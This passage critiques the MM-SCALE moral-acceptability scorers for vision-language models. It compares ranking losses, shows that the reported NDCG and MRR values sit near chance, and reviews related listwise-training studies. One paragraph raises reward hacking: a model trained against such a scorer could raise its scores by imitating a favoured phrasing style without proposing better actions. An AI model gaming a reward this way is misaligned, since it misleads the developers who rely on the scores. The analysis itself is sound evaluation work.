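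Park and colleagues don't explain how they formed BPO's pairs. They could have used every pair in a set, one random pair, the highest- and lowest-ranked scenarios, or one acceptable and one unacceptable scenario. In the LiPO experiments, Liu and colleagues applied their pairwise losses to every pair, partly because this worked better than sampling one pair at a time.

BCE treats scenarios separately and discards their grades, while BPO and ListMLE compare scenarios with each other. Neither baseline learns the grades one scenario at a time. If ListMLE beats BCE, the cause could be the finer grades or the comparison within sets, and these experiments can't separate the two. A run with only squared error would have helped, since it uses the finer grades without comparing scenarios.

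The first version of MM-SCALE cites Zhang and colleagues and Zong and colleagues for these baselines. Both groups trained VLMs to write different replies. VLGuard's training also uses a cross-entropy loss, but over the next word of a response instead of a yes/no label. MM-SCALE's baselines use the same kind of label as the earlier work (a preference or a yes/no) but train the model to produce a different output.

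### Why a fixed threshold needs squared error

ListMLE trains a model to put scores in the right order but doesn't set their overall level. A model trained only with ListMLE could score the three discomfort scenarios 0.8, 0.1 and −0.9. A filter with a threshold of 2.5 would reject all three actions, even though people rated each of them 3 or higher.

A developer could try to fix this after training by adding one constant to every score, chosen to best match human ratings. This can correct an offset shared by all images, but the offset can differ from image to image. Li and colleagues make the same point about reward models in general, where a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts.

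Squared error solves the problem during training by tying each score to the scenario's mean rating. It also gives the head's final constant a gradient. In the table above, its three gradients add up to −24, which pushes all the scores up strongly, while ListMLE's add up to zero.

The two losses conflict slightly. If the scores were exactly 5, 4 and 3, squared error would be zero, but ListMLE would still push the top score up and the bottom one down, because wider gaps always lower its loss. With equal weight on ListMLE and the sum of squared errors, the combined loss for this set is lowest at scores of about 5.15, 4.01 and 2.85, which are close enough to the ratings for a threshold to make sense. The weight matters most early in training, when the squared-error gradients are more than ten times as large as those from ListMLE.

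BCE models need their own conversion before their outputs can be compared with the 2.5 threshold. If the output is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so every scenario would fall below the threshold. If it is the raw score *s*, then 2.5 corresponds to a 92% probability of being acceptable, which is a much stricter standard than the cut-off used to produce the labels.

### How this differs from DPO and the original LiPO

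In MM-SCALE's training, the scenarios are inputs to the model, and their wording comes from people or NormBank. The training uses neither a reference model nor the probability of any text, whereas DPO changes how likely a model is to generate certain answers relative to a frozen reference model.

A DPO version would need a prompt, such as the image with the question "What would be an acceptable thing to do here?", and would treat the scenarios as possible answers. Training would make the model more likely to answer "owning up to and returning what was stolen" than a lower-rated scenario. This would change which actions the model suggests when asked. The first version does not include this training run.

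Park and colleagues named their method LiPO after Liu and colleagues' framework, but the two train different things. In the original experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from a language model, ranked them with a separate reward model, and trained the language model's own answer probabilities against a reference. They preferred LambdaLoss as the loss, and ListMLE was one of the alternatives they compared it with. Evidence that the original LiPO works well therefore doesn't directly apply to MM-SCALE.

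Training a scorer may change what the VLM writes, because the LoRA corrections alter layers that the model also uses to produce text. The loss doesn't control this side effect, so the replies could become more considerate, get worse or barely change. A developer can restore the original chatbot by switching the corrections off.

### What a scorer could be used for

Most simply, a program could generate several possible actions for a photographed situation and pick the one with the highest score. The scores could also be used to filter out actions below some threshold, or as a reward for training another model. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, call reward models essential to training VLMs because they assess the quality of outputs. Park and colleagues did not test any of these uses.

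Only filtering requires scores on a fixed scale; ranking depends just on their order. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which model is best under the usual RLHF objective. A scorer trained with ListMLE alone could therefore supply rewards for actions under the same image, even though its scores can't be meaningfully compared with a fixed threshold.

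A scorer that is accurate on a test set may still not be useful for these jobs. When Li and colleagues used their scoring heads to pick the best of 16 generated answers, a head's rank on the benchmark did not predict how well it picked. They then retrained a head on the generating model's own answers, labelled by automatic checks. The answers it picked contained fewer invented objects, although it scored lower on the benchmarks.

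A scorer can also learn to recognise who wrote a text. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The head did worse than chance on a benchmark and consistently chose captions with more invented objects. MM-SCALE may have a similar problem, because some of its scenarios come from NormBank and annotators wrote others. If people tended to rate one source higher, the head could learn to reward that source's style while appearing to judge actions. A model trained to earn high scores could then raise them by changing its phrasing, without proposing better actions.

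## What gains were reported and how far the metrics support them

In the first version of MM-SCALE, Park and colleagues report that ListMLE ranked scenarios better than either baseline on all four VLMs. All the training results below come from that version. The ranges in the table run from the weakest of the four models to the strongest.

| Measure | ListMLE | ListMLE compared with BPO |
|---|---|---|
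| NDCG@5 | 0.86 to 0.89 | Higher by 0.03 to 0.04 |
| MRR | 0.54 to 0.60 | Higher by 0.05 to 0.07 |
| AUC-Safety | 0.72 to 0.79 | Higher by 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Unsafe Rate (lower is better) | | Higher by 0.03 to 0.05, so worse |

BPO, the pairwise baseline, scored 0.82 to 0.86 on NDCG@5. BCE, the yes/no baseline, did far worse than both BPO and the listwise method, with an MRR of 0.38 to 0.42.

Four models with different designs all show modest but consistent gains over BPO. It is harder to tell whether any of them ranks moral scenarios well, because a random ordering would score surprisingly high on two of the measures. The chance levels below follow from the definitions of the measures and are not results from the paper.

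### NDCG@5 is high even for a random order

NDCG@5 rewards a model for placing highly rated scenarios near the top. It uses the same gain and rank discount as LambdaLoss, with *y*ᵢ as the human rating of the scenario that the model puts in position *i*:

DCG@5 = the sum, over positions *i* from 1 to 5, of (2^*y*ᵢ − 1) / log₂(*i* + 1)

NDCG@5 is this total divided by the total for the human order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The "@5" means only the first five positions count, which makes no difference if the list has five scenarios or fewer.

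Suppose people rated three scenarios 5, 4 and 2. A model can put them in six orders. The next table gives each order's NDCG, along with two other measures that come up later.

| Model's order, by human rating | NDCG | Reciprocal rank | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5, 2, 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4, 5, 2 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4, 2, 5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
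| 2, 5, 4 | 0.72 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| Average (random order) | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

A model that reverses every ranking still scores 0.67, and one that guesses at random scores 0.83 on average. A reader who assumes the scale starts at zero would mistake chance performance for a good result.

Another weakness is that ranking an action people find unacceptable above one they find acceptable lowers the score by only 0.04 (second row), while swapping the two acceptable actions lowers it by 0.14 (third row). This happens because the exponential gain rises more from 4 to 5 than from 2 to 4, and the discount changes more between the first two places than between later ones. Using the rating itself as the gain would raise the scores of a random order (to 0.92) and the worst order (to 0.82).

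The chance level depends on the ratings in each list. Every order scores 1 if all the scenarios tie, while a random order scores 0.77 if people rated them 5, 3 and 1. Human ratings in MM-SCALE cluster at the acceptable end, which raises the chance level. If each scenario is drawn independently from the distribution of ratings in the second version, a random order scores about 0.92 on lists of two and 0.88 on lists of three. The chance level is somewhat lower for longer lists, such as 0.85 for four scenarios rated 5, 4, 4 and 3.

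The first version's lists averaged 3.48 scenarios, so if its ratings had the same distribution, ListMLE's 0.86 to 0.89 would be about what guessing gives, and BPO's 0.82 to 0.86 would be at chance or slightly below it. But the first version's ratings had a different mix, and the scenarios under one image may be more spread out than independent draws. Both could lower the chance level. Without the scores for random orderings of the actual test lists, we can't tell whether these models beat chance, or by how much.

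This problem has a standard remedy. De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AssayBench*, test how well language models can rank genes by their effect in laboratory experiments. Some experiments are easier to predict than others, so they rescale NDCG separately for each one:

adjusted NDCG = (NDCG − chance) / (1 − chance)

A random ranking now scores 0 on average, and a perfect one still scores 1. The chance level can be computed without simulation. In a random order, the expected gain at every position is the average gain, so the chance level is the NDCG with that average in every position. For ratings of 5, 4 and 2, the average gain is 16.3, which gives the 0.83 in the table.

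ListMLE's chance-adjusted scores on MM-SCALE depend heavily on the chance baseline, which is missing. They would be a respectable 0.39 to 0.52 if the baseline was 0.77, but −0.17 to 0.08 if it was 0.88.

Adjusting for chance also makes the gain over BPO look larger. If guessing scores 0.88, a perfect ranking scores only 0.12 more, and a gain of 0.03 to 0.04 is a quarter to a third of that difference. If guessing scores 0.77, the same gain is about a sixth. A small difference in NDCG@5 still shows that one method did better than another on the same lists, even when the scores themselves are uninformative.

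### The MRR values are at or below chance

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on where the model ranks the top-rated scenario. A list scores 1 if the model ranks that scenario first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. MRR is the average score over all lists.

In a random order of *n* scenarios, the top-rated one is equally likely to land in any position, so the expected score is:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

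| Scenarios in the list | MRR of a random order |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.46 |

Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, warn that MRR can't be compared between datasets with different numbers of candidates. They work with knowledge graphs, which are large networks of facts in which a model has to pick the right entity to complete a statement. One of their four models, TuckER, had a higher MRR on a graph of 14 entities than on one of 40,559. After they adjusted for chance, with the same kind of formula as for NDCG, it did better on the large graph. (Their formula for the chance level, ln *n* / (*n* − 1), treats ranks as continuous. This works for thousands of candidates, but for a list of five it gives 0.40 instead of 0.46.)

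MM-SCALE's lists vary in length, with an average of 3.48 scenarios in the first version. At that average, random ranking would give an MRR of at least about 0.57. The minimum occurs when 52% of the lists have three scenarios and 48% have four. A wider spread of lengths would raise the random MRR, because it falls more and more slowly as lists get longer.

ListMLE's reported MRR of 0.54 to 0.60 is about what guessing would achieve. BPO's MRR, inferred from the margins to be between 0.47 and 0.55, is below chance. BCE's 0.38 to 0.42 is lower than a random order would score on average for any list length up to five. To produce scores that low, training would have had to teach the BCE models to avoid the best action.

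That is hard to believe, because BCE doesn't train a model to prefer the second-best action to the best one. At worst, the model should order acceptable scenarios at random, and it should still rank them above unacceptable ones fairly often. More likely, Park and colleagues computed MRR in a way that differs from the simple definition.

### Ties, grouping and other possible causes

Tied scores could produce such numbers. If a model gives several scenarios the same score, the evaluation program still has to order them. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) distinguishes three rules, which place the correct item at the top of its tied group, at the bottom or at a random position. It recommends the random rule because the first inflates the model's results and the second unfairly lowers them.

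The bottom rule could explain the BCE result. If a model gave every scenario in a list the same score and the program put the top-rated one last, MRR would be 0.33 for lists of three and 0.25 for lists of four. BCE's values lie between these and the chance level, as they would if BCE models gave tied scores to only some scenarios.

A score head produces numbers with many digits, so exact ties should be rare. They become common if the program first converts the scores to yes or no, and they can also come from rounding. In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) studied models that rank search results and store numbers in the 16-bit BF16 format, which saves memory but has few significant digits. In this format, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so a yes/no model that is very confident about two acceptable scenarios would give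 them the same score.

The way ties are broken can have a large effect on the metrics. Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, which Yang and colleagues tested, had a reported MRR of 78.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100) in BF16. Averaged over all possible orders of the tied items, its MRR was 69.4, with a gap of 38 points between the best and worst orders. Its reported NDCG was higher than another model's, 75.0 to 74.5, but when Yang and colleagues computed only the final scores at higher precision, it was lower, 73.4 to 74.3. This small change also cut the 38-point gap to 1.2.

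In their tests, arbitrary tie-breaking always made models look better, probably because relevant documents tended to come first in the data. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) describes a similar bias in tests of recommendation systems, where the program lists the correct item first among the candidates. Ties could explain MM-SCALE's low values only if the bias ran the other way, with top-rated scenarios stored late in each list or counted at the bottom of their tied group.

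Ties in the human ratings can also lower the best achievable MRR. Suppose two scenarios under one image both have a mean rating of 5, and the program names one of them the top-rated scenario. A model that correctly puts both above the rest has an even chance of placing the named one second, so its expected score is only 0.75. Ties could help explain why ListMLE's values are so low, but they don't change the chance level and couldn't push a model below it. If the program accepted either scenario as correct, the chance level would rise, and the reported values would look even worse.

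*Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) recommends reporting how many lists contain ties, which rule broke them, and what the metric would be under another rule. For MM-SCALE this would take a few lines of code and no new training.

The test lists may also have been longer than the ranked sets. The cut-off in NDCG@5 would be unnecessary if no list had more than five scenarios. Perhaps Park and colleagues pooled scenarios from several images before ranking them. A random order averages an MRR of 0.41 on lists of six and 0.29 on lists of ten. With lists of ten, all three methods would be above chance, and ListMLE would be far above it.

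A ranking across images would depend on the overall level of each image's scores, which ListMLE does not constrain. A good result would be encouraging, since the model would have learned a roughly common scale without being directly trained to do so, but it wouldn't show that the model can choose between actions in one situation.

Finally, the program may have defined the top-rated scenario more strictly. If, for example, it counted only scenarios rated 5 and gave zero to every list without one, MRR would fall for all methods. The chance level would also fall, so ListMLE's result would look better than it does now.

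### A Kendall's tau that does not fit

Park and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Guessing gives 0 on average for a list of any length, so tau is easier to interpret than NDCG or MRR. ListMLE reached 0.68, BPO 0.60 and BCE 0.55.

These are good results. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.68 means the model ordered 84% of pairs as people did, compared with 80% for BPO and about 78% for BCE.

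The pairwise error rates don't fit the MRR values, however. If a model gets 16% of pairs wrong, and its mistakes fall evenly on all pairs, then each of the other scenarios has a 16% chance of ranking above the best one. A list of average length has 2.48 other scenarios, so the best scenario's expected position is 1 + 2.48 × 0.16, or about 1.4. The average of 1/rank can't be lower than 1 divided by the average rank, so the MRR should be at least 0.72, but Park and colleagues report 0.54 to 0.60. For BCE, the same calculation gives at least 0.64, and they report 0.38 to 0.42.

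The model probably makes fewer mistakes on the best scenario than on a middling one, because the best scenario is further from most of the others. If mistakes were concentrated on the best scenario instead, these bounds would be lower. But it would be very strange for a model to order 78% of pairs correctly and still pick the best scenario less often than random guessing would.

The reported values would be possible with longer lists, because in a list of ten the same error rates allow an MRR as low as 0.41 for ListMLE and 0.33 for BCE. The conflict could also arise because the tau and MRR results come from different test lists. The NDCG@5 values reported with tau differ from those in the main comparison, which suggests that the two sets of results don't come from exactly the same runs or evaluation.

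Agreement between the human annotators gives another reason to doubt that tau refers to scenarios under one image. In the second version, one annotator agreed with the other two on 72% of pairs at least a point apart, and this rose only to 80% after Park and colleagues left out the scenarios with the most disagreement. A model that ordered 84% of *all* pairs correctly, including the close ones, would agree with the group more often than one annotator agrees with the other two on the clear cases. This is possible, because a mean of three ratings is less noisy than one person's rating and the first version had dropped the most contested scenarios. But it would be a remarkable result for models of this size, and the rest of the evidence doesn't suggest such strong performance.

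(The second version's tau of about 0.69 on real photographs is so close to 0.68 that it may be left over from the first version's experiments.)

### AUC-Safety gives the best evidence of learning

AUC-Safety measures how well a model's scores separate acceptable from unacceptable scenarios, with the boundary at a mean rating of 2.5. It is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable scenario scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, regardless of how many scenarios an image has or how the ratings are distributed.

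ListMLE reached 0.72 to 0.79, so it ordered roughly three in four of these pairs correctly, which is clearly better than chance. The problems above affect this result least, because it doesn't depend on list length or on which scenario counts as the top one.

LLaVA-OneVision appears in both versions, and its result without fine-tuning in the second is close to a control. It scored only 0.52 to 0.53 on nearly the same measure. The comparison is imperfect because the data had changed and the untuned model had to answer with a whole number from 1 to 5, which creates ties. Still, the gap is wide, so fine-tuning on human ratings probably taught these models something about what people find acceptable.

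ListMLE's AUC was much higher than the roughly 0.6 expected from a model that scored scenarios purely by which image generator made the picture. That estimate assumes that the share of unacceptable scenarios differs between the two generators by the full 15.7 percentage points seen in the second version's ratings, and that about a fifth to a quarter of all scenarios are unacceptable. A more serious possibility is that the models relied on the wording of the scenarios. "Forces Catherine to stay" sounds bad whatever the picture shows, and AUC doesn't show whether a model uses the image.

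AUC also includes many easy comparisons. Most of its pairs compare scenarios from different images, such as a theft in a shop and an act of kindness on a beach. A model can do well on these without knowing which of two similar actions people prefer in the same situation, which is what ranked sets are meant to teach.

ListMLE's large lead over BCE on AUC-Safety is odd, because BCE trains a model to separate scenarios at 2.5, which is exactly what AUC-Safety tests, while ListMLE doesn't use that boundary. The lead suggests that the BCE models were poorly trained. Each batch held the scenarios for a single image, and these would often all have been acceptable. BCE would then raise every score, and the next mixed or mostly unacceptable batch would have to lower some of them again. A larger batch with scenarios from many images, or a different learning rate, might have closed much of the gap.

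ListMLE's lead over BPO is more informative. Both losses compare scenarios for the same image, and neither fixes the overall level of the scores. ListMLE leads by 0.03 to 0.04 in all four models, on a measure with a known chance level. This is the best reason in the first version to think that the models learned more from the ratings with ListMLE than with BPO.

### Why the Unsafe Rate got worse

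ListMLE did worse than BPO only on the Unsafe Rate, the share of unacceptable scenarios that a model scores above 2.5. This may be the most important measure for a developer who wants to filter out unacceptable actions.

ListMLE separated acceptable from unacceptable scenarios better than BPO did, as measured by AUC-Safety, but it let more unacceptable ones through. Both can be true because the Unsafe Rate also depends on the level of the scores, which neither ranking loss determines. If ListMLE's scores were slightly higher than BPO's overall, more scenarios of both kinds would pass a threshold of 2.5.

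The shift need not be large. If the scores of unacceptable scenarios follow a bell curve and about half of them exceed 2.5, raising every score by a tenth of a standard deviation would raise the Unsafe Rate by 0.04, about the size of the reported difference, without changing AUC.

A difference in level fits the two results better than a second possible explanation, that BPO concentrates on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios. If each of its pairs contained one of each, BPO would train only on that distinction, while ListMLE would also train on the order of the acceptable scenarios. But BPO should then have had the better AUC-Safety too, and it had the worse one.

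Random offsets don't explain why the difference goes the same way in all four models, since they would favour ListMLE in some and BPO in others. Something systematic seems to raise ListMLE's scores relative to BPO's, perhaps because training changes the layers below the score head. The gradients on the scores can't be the cause, since they sum to zero under both losses.

The Unsafe Rate also has no fixed chance level. A model can get a perfect rate of zero by giving every scenario a 1, or the worst possible rate by giving every scenario a 5. A model that assigned ratings at random, in the same proportions as people in the second version, would have a rate of at least 0.58, because at least 58% of those ratings are above 2.5. A fair comparison also has to account for acceptable scenarios that a model rejects. One way is to set each model's threshold so that it rejects, say, 10% of acceptable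 scenarios, then count how many unacceptable ones it accepts. ListMLE would do better than BPO on this measure if its higher AUC holds near that threshold.

### Longer lists, more data and calibration

Park and colleagues also varied the length of the training lists and the amount of training data. The gains levelled off at about four scenarios per list and about half of the data.

Improvement up to a list length of four could come entirely from the extra data, since going from two scenarios per image to four doubles the number of ratings and raises the number of pairs from one to six. To separate the effect of length from that of extra ratings, one could hold the number of ratings fixed and compare, for example, 2,000 lists of four with 4,000 lists of two. Both contain 8,000 ratings, but the first contains 12,000 pairs and the second only 4,000. If the lists of four did better, that would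 support collecting longer lists but not using a listwise loss, because a pairwise loss could also use all 12,000 pairs.

The size of MM-SCALE's sets can also explain the levelling off after four scenarios. The sets average 3.48 scenarios and have at most five, so raising the limit from four to five only adds one scenario to the sets that have five.

Half of the training data is about 14,500 scenarios, if nine-tenths of the 32,212 were used for training. That may be enough for a model to learn what it can from the ratings. But the scores could also level off while the model is still improving, because NDCG@5 has little room between chance and 1, and noise in the ratings limits how closely any model can match them. More data of the same kind might still help with rare situations that hardly affect an average.

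For their calibration test, Park and colleagues added squared error to ListMLE. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the scenarios it scores at 4 have human ratings that average about 4. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between scores and human ratings across groups of scenarios with similar scores. Because ListMLE alone doesn't tie scores to the rating scale, any calibration the combined models achieved comes mainly from the squared error. Good calibration also doesn't imply good ranking, since a model that gave every scenario the overall mean rating would have no calibration error but couldn't rank them.

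### The missing comparisons

The first version gives no results for the four VLMs before fine-tuning, so its tables show which training method did best but not how much any of them improved the models. A new score head produces meaningless scores until it has been trained, so the natural control is to ask each VLM for a rating from 1 to 5 in words. The second version's result for LLaVA-OneVision provides part of the missing baseline for AUC, but not for NDCG@5. Untuned models in the second version score 0.93 to 0.95 on NDCG@5, higher than every fine-tuned model in the first, and the second version's shorter lists could account for much of that difference.

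There are no error bars or repeated runs either, but the size of the test set allows a rough estimate of the error from the choice of test images. The test set is a tenth of the images, or about 926, and the reciprocal rank of a single list has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the standard error of each MRR is about 0.01. The standard error of the difference between two methods is at most about 0.014, as long as their errors aren't negatively related. A difference of 0.05 to 0.07 is several times larger, so the choice of test images probably didn't produce it.

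Results could also vary between training runs, because the initial score head and the order of the training sets are random and each update used only one set. Two runs of the same method could differ by several hundredths, and only repeated runs would show by how much. ListMLE beat BPO on all four VLMs, which suggests a real difference, since this would happen only one time in 16 if the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent. But the four models shared the same data and settings, so a learning rate that happened to suit ListMLE would have helped it in all four comparisons.

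The most important missing experiment is a run that trains with a pairwise loss on every pair. The meaning of the existing comparison depends on how Park and colleagues built BPO's pairs. Suppose BPO used only pairs with one acceptable and one unacceptable scenario. A set rated 5, 4, 3 and 2 has six pairs, but BPO would use only the three that include the scenario rated 2. It would learn nothing from a set rated 5, 4 and 3, which has no such pairs. ListMLE uses the full ranking in both sets. Its advantage would then come from using the grades that BPO discarded, and a pairwise loss that kept them might do just as well.

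Two further runs would separate the effect of graded labels from the effect of lists. One would use the pairwise logistic loss on all untied pairs, ordered by mean rating. The other would use a listwise loss on yes/no labels, with one of the methods for tied groups. Together with ListMLE and a BPO model restricted to pairs across the boundary, they would cover all four combinations of label and loss. Each method would need its own learning rate and several random seeds. For sets of three to five scenarios, the gradients of ListMLE and the all-pairs loss are so similar that the pairwise run would probably come close to ListMLE's results. If it did, the gain in the first version would be evidence for collecting graded ratings, and developers could train on them with their existing pairwise tools.

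## Whether lists beat pairs in other training experiments

MM-SCALE does not compare a listwise loss with a pairwise loss on every pair. Other researchers have made that comparison, or a similar one, on text summaries, chatbot answers and robot rewards, and ListMLE and the all-pairs loss performed about equally. Some listwise methods for vision-language models and image generators have brought larger gains, but usually together with extra comparisons, new data or finer labels.

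### Eight responses and every pair

In the LiPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained T5-large, an older language model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply helpfully in dialogue. For each prompt, an earlier version of the model generated eight responses. A larger reward model compared every response with every other, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. The pairwise methods used all the pairs in a list (up to 28), so DPO and ListMLE learned from the same responses, ranked the same way.

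Two models judged how often the trained model's output beat a reference text. One was the reward model that had supplied the labels, and its results are the "proxy reward" figures below. The other was PaLM 2, a Google language model.

| Loss | Reddit, proxy reward | Reddit, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, proxy reward | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
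| ListMLE | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LambdaLoss | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

ListMLE did no better than DPO. Their proxy reward scores differed by half a point or less, and each score has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points. LambdaLoss beat DPO by 2.1 points on Reddit and 1.5 on dialogue. The proxy reward may overstate this advantage, because the same reward model labelled the training data and LambdaLoss uses more of the detail in those labels. But LambdaLoss also scored higher with PaLM 2 as the judge, by 1.2 points on Reddit and 3.1 on dialogue. The margins account only for the choice of test prompts, and another training run could shift the results further.

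People preferred LambdaLoss too. Mechanical Turk workers compared the three trained models' responses to the same prompt. For summaries, they chose the LambdaLoss model's response 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and ListMLE's 16%, and the rest were ties. For dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. The quality ratings were much closer, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 out of 5 for the summaries, so LambdaLoss's large lead probably reflects a small difference that many raters noticed.

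Liu and colleagues' smallest test is the one most like moral ratings, because people ranked the replies. It used prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset with exactly three ranked replies. LambdaLoss beat the reference text on 27.1% of the 155 test prompts, DPO on 25.5% and ListMLE on 23.5%. DPO's lead over ListMLE is therefore about three prompts, and LambdaLoss's lead over DPO is two or three, which is too few to rank the methods.

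Liu and colleagues say ListMLE gave weak results because it forces a complete order on the list and ignores the rating values. All-pairs DPO also ignores the values, though Liu and colleagues suspect that pairs are less prone to bad behaviour on whole lists. Rating values could therefore explain why LambdaLoss beat both methods, but not why ListMLE would trail DPO, and the results provide little evidence that it does. The OpenAssistant test had no rating values. Its labels came from the ranks alone and were equally spaced (0.83, 0.50 and 0.17), so any real advantage for LambdaLoss there would have to come from how it weights different positions in the ranking.

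They also tested the two parts of that weight separately, the gap in gain and the gap in rank discount. The full weight worked best on both tasks, which suggests that rating values and position both helped.

Squared error did badly, with a proxy reward of only 49.4% on Reddit, but this is weak evidence about using it in MM-SCALE. The score in LiPO is a log-ratio and the labels run from 0 to 1, so squared error trains the model to make even the worst of the eight responses more likely than before. A score head avoids this problem because raising one scenario's score doesn't reduce the probability of anything else.

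### The same rankings with two losses

In October 2026, Haldar and colleagues repeated the comparison of DPO with its Plackett-Luce version on newer models. Five language models answered each prompt, and a reward model ranked the answers. The researchers kept only lists in which neighbouring scores were at least 0.5 apart. Each update used 160 pairs for DPO and 16 lists of five answers, which also contain 160 pairs, for the Plackett-Luce version.

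They measured how well each trained model's probabilities matched the ranking with Spearman's correlation, which is 0 on average for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The listwise version was slightly ahead at all three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Model size | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| 7 billion | 0.448 | 0.453 |

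The differences for the smallest and largest models are several times the standard error over five training runs, but the difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is smaller than the standard error. A gain of 0.005 to 0.013 on this scale would be hard to notice in use, even where it is real.

The choice of listwise loss made a bigger difference. Haldar and colleagues propose six listwise losses that give more weight to answers further apart in the ranking. The best raised the smallest model's correlation to 0.165. But four of the six scored between 0.093 and 0.105, about the same as ordinary DPO, so using whole lists was not enough to produce a gain.

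Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, ran a similar test with pictures. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, ranked images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing its task. The researchers trained a separate reward model on these rankings, then used its rewards to train the arm. The VLM only supplied the labels and was not itself trained.

Katkuri and colleagues fitted the reward model in two ways. One used the Plackett-Luce probability of each full ranking, and the other split the ranking into all its pairs and used Bradley-Terry. Both methods used four rankings from the VLM per training round. A further baseline used the VLM's judgments of four separate pairs instead. The table gives the arm's average success rate over five runs.

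| Task | Plackett-Luce, lists of 3 / 4 / 5 | All pairs, lists of 3 / 4 / 5 | Four separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 74% / 86% / 81% | 83% / 84% / 89% | 89% |
| Closing a door | 40% / 48% / 54% | 44% / 52% / 47% | 39% |
| Pressing a button | 22% / 41% / 26% | 36% / 45% / 7% | 38% |

The all-pairs loss did better in six of the nine matched comparisons and Plackett-Luce in three, and their overall averages were 54% and 52% respectively. The largest gap favoured Plackett-Luce, 26% to 7% on the button with lists of five. Its p-value was 0.045 before correction for the number of tests and 0.405 after, and no other gap came close to significance. Success varied so much between runs that this experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

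More comparisons didn't clearly help either. Four lists of five contain 40 pairs, ten times as many as the baseline with four separate pairs, yet that baseline averaged 55%. The VLM may have ranked five similar pictures less accurately than two. The pairs within a list also share pictures, so ten pairs from five pictures contain less information than ten pairs from twenty pictures.

Katkuri and colleagues cite a proof that, with enough data, Plackett-Luce uses rankings more efficiently than the all-pairs method. They also cite other work in which splitting the same rankings into pairs was faster and performed better in practice.

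### Ranked images and captions for vision-language models

A VLM can also learn from lists in which the text stays the same and the image changes. In *LPOI*, Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025) used such lists to reduce hallucinations, which here means descriptions of things the picture doesn't show. Suppose the question is what colour someone's outfit is. A program finds the outfit and hides more and more of it, producing five images in which it goes from fully visible to fully hidden. ListMLE then trains the VLM to make the original answer most likely with the full image and less likely each time more of the outfit is hidden.

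The scores are log-ratios, as in DPO, but DPO's derivation from RLHF doesn't apply here. Different images make different prompts, so the *Z* terms no longer cancel. The loss may still be useful.

On Object HalBench, LLaVA-v1.5-7B mentioned objects that weren't in the image in 49.7% of its descriptions before preference training. Ordinary DPO reduced the rate to 42.3%. mDPO, which adds one randomly cropped image as a bad example, reduced it to 30.7%, and LPOI reduced it to 24.3%. LPOI also did better than mDPO when Pesaran zadeh and colleagues used each method to train a different VLM, Idefics2-8B, for 20 hours on one GPU.

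Much of this gain may come from the new images. Neither DPO nor mDPO trained on the lists of masked pictures, so LPOI had more examples and more carefully chosen ones. LPOI also drew attention to the hidden area with a mark such as a red circle. Idefics2-8B hallucinated on 35% of another benchmark, MMHalBench, when LPOI used the mark and on 40% when it didn't, the same rate as with mDPO.

Longer lists helped on Object HalBench, where the hallucination rate for Idefics2-8B fell from 7.3% with three images to 5.3% with five, but made no difference on MMHalBench. Longer lists also included more masked images. A pairwise loss on all ten image pairs would show how much the listwise formula contributed, but Pesaran zadeh and colleagues didn't report one. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, combine listwise ranking over images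 with a new dataset of picture pairs that are similar in meaning but visually distinct, so their gains could also come from either the ranking or the added images.

In video-caption experiments from March 2026, Blume and colleagues trained two VLMs on chains of captions, each with one more error than the last. Plackett-Luce DPO used the whole chain, while ordinary DPO used only the top two captions. A third method, MPO, used every caption but treated all except the best as equally bad.

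On the PE-Video test set, a language model graded the trained VLMs' captions from 1 to 10. Plackett-Luce produced small but consistent gains in relevance. PerceptionLM-1B scored 7.57 with DPO, 7.57 with MPO and 7.67 with Plackett-Luce, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 7.33, 7.35 and 7.46 respectively. In a human comparison on 100 videos, people preferred Plackett-Luce to DPO 56% of the time. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to Plackett-Luce would occur about one time in seven.

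Blume and colleagues also trained on the full chains with a pairwise hinge loss, which penalises the model only when a worse caption scores higher than a better one. Averaged over both VLMs and all four PE-Video grades (relevance, descriptiveness, order of events and fluency), Plackett-Luce beat top-two DPO by 0.11 points, and the hinge loss beat top-two DPO by 0.08. A pairwise loss trained on every caption therefore achieved most of the gain.

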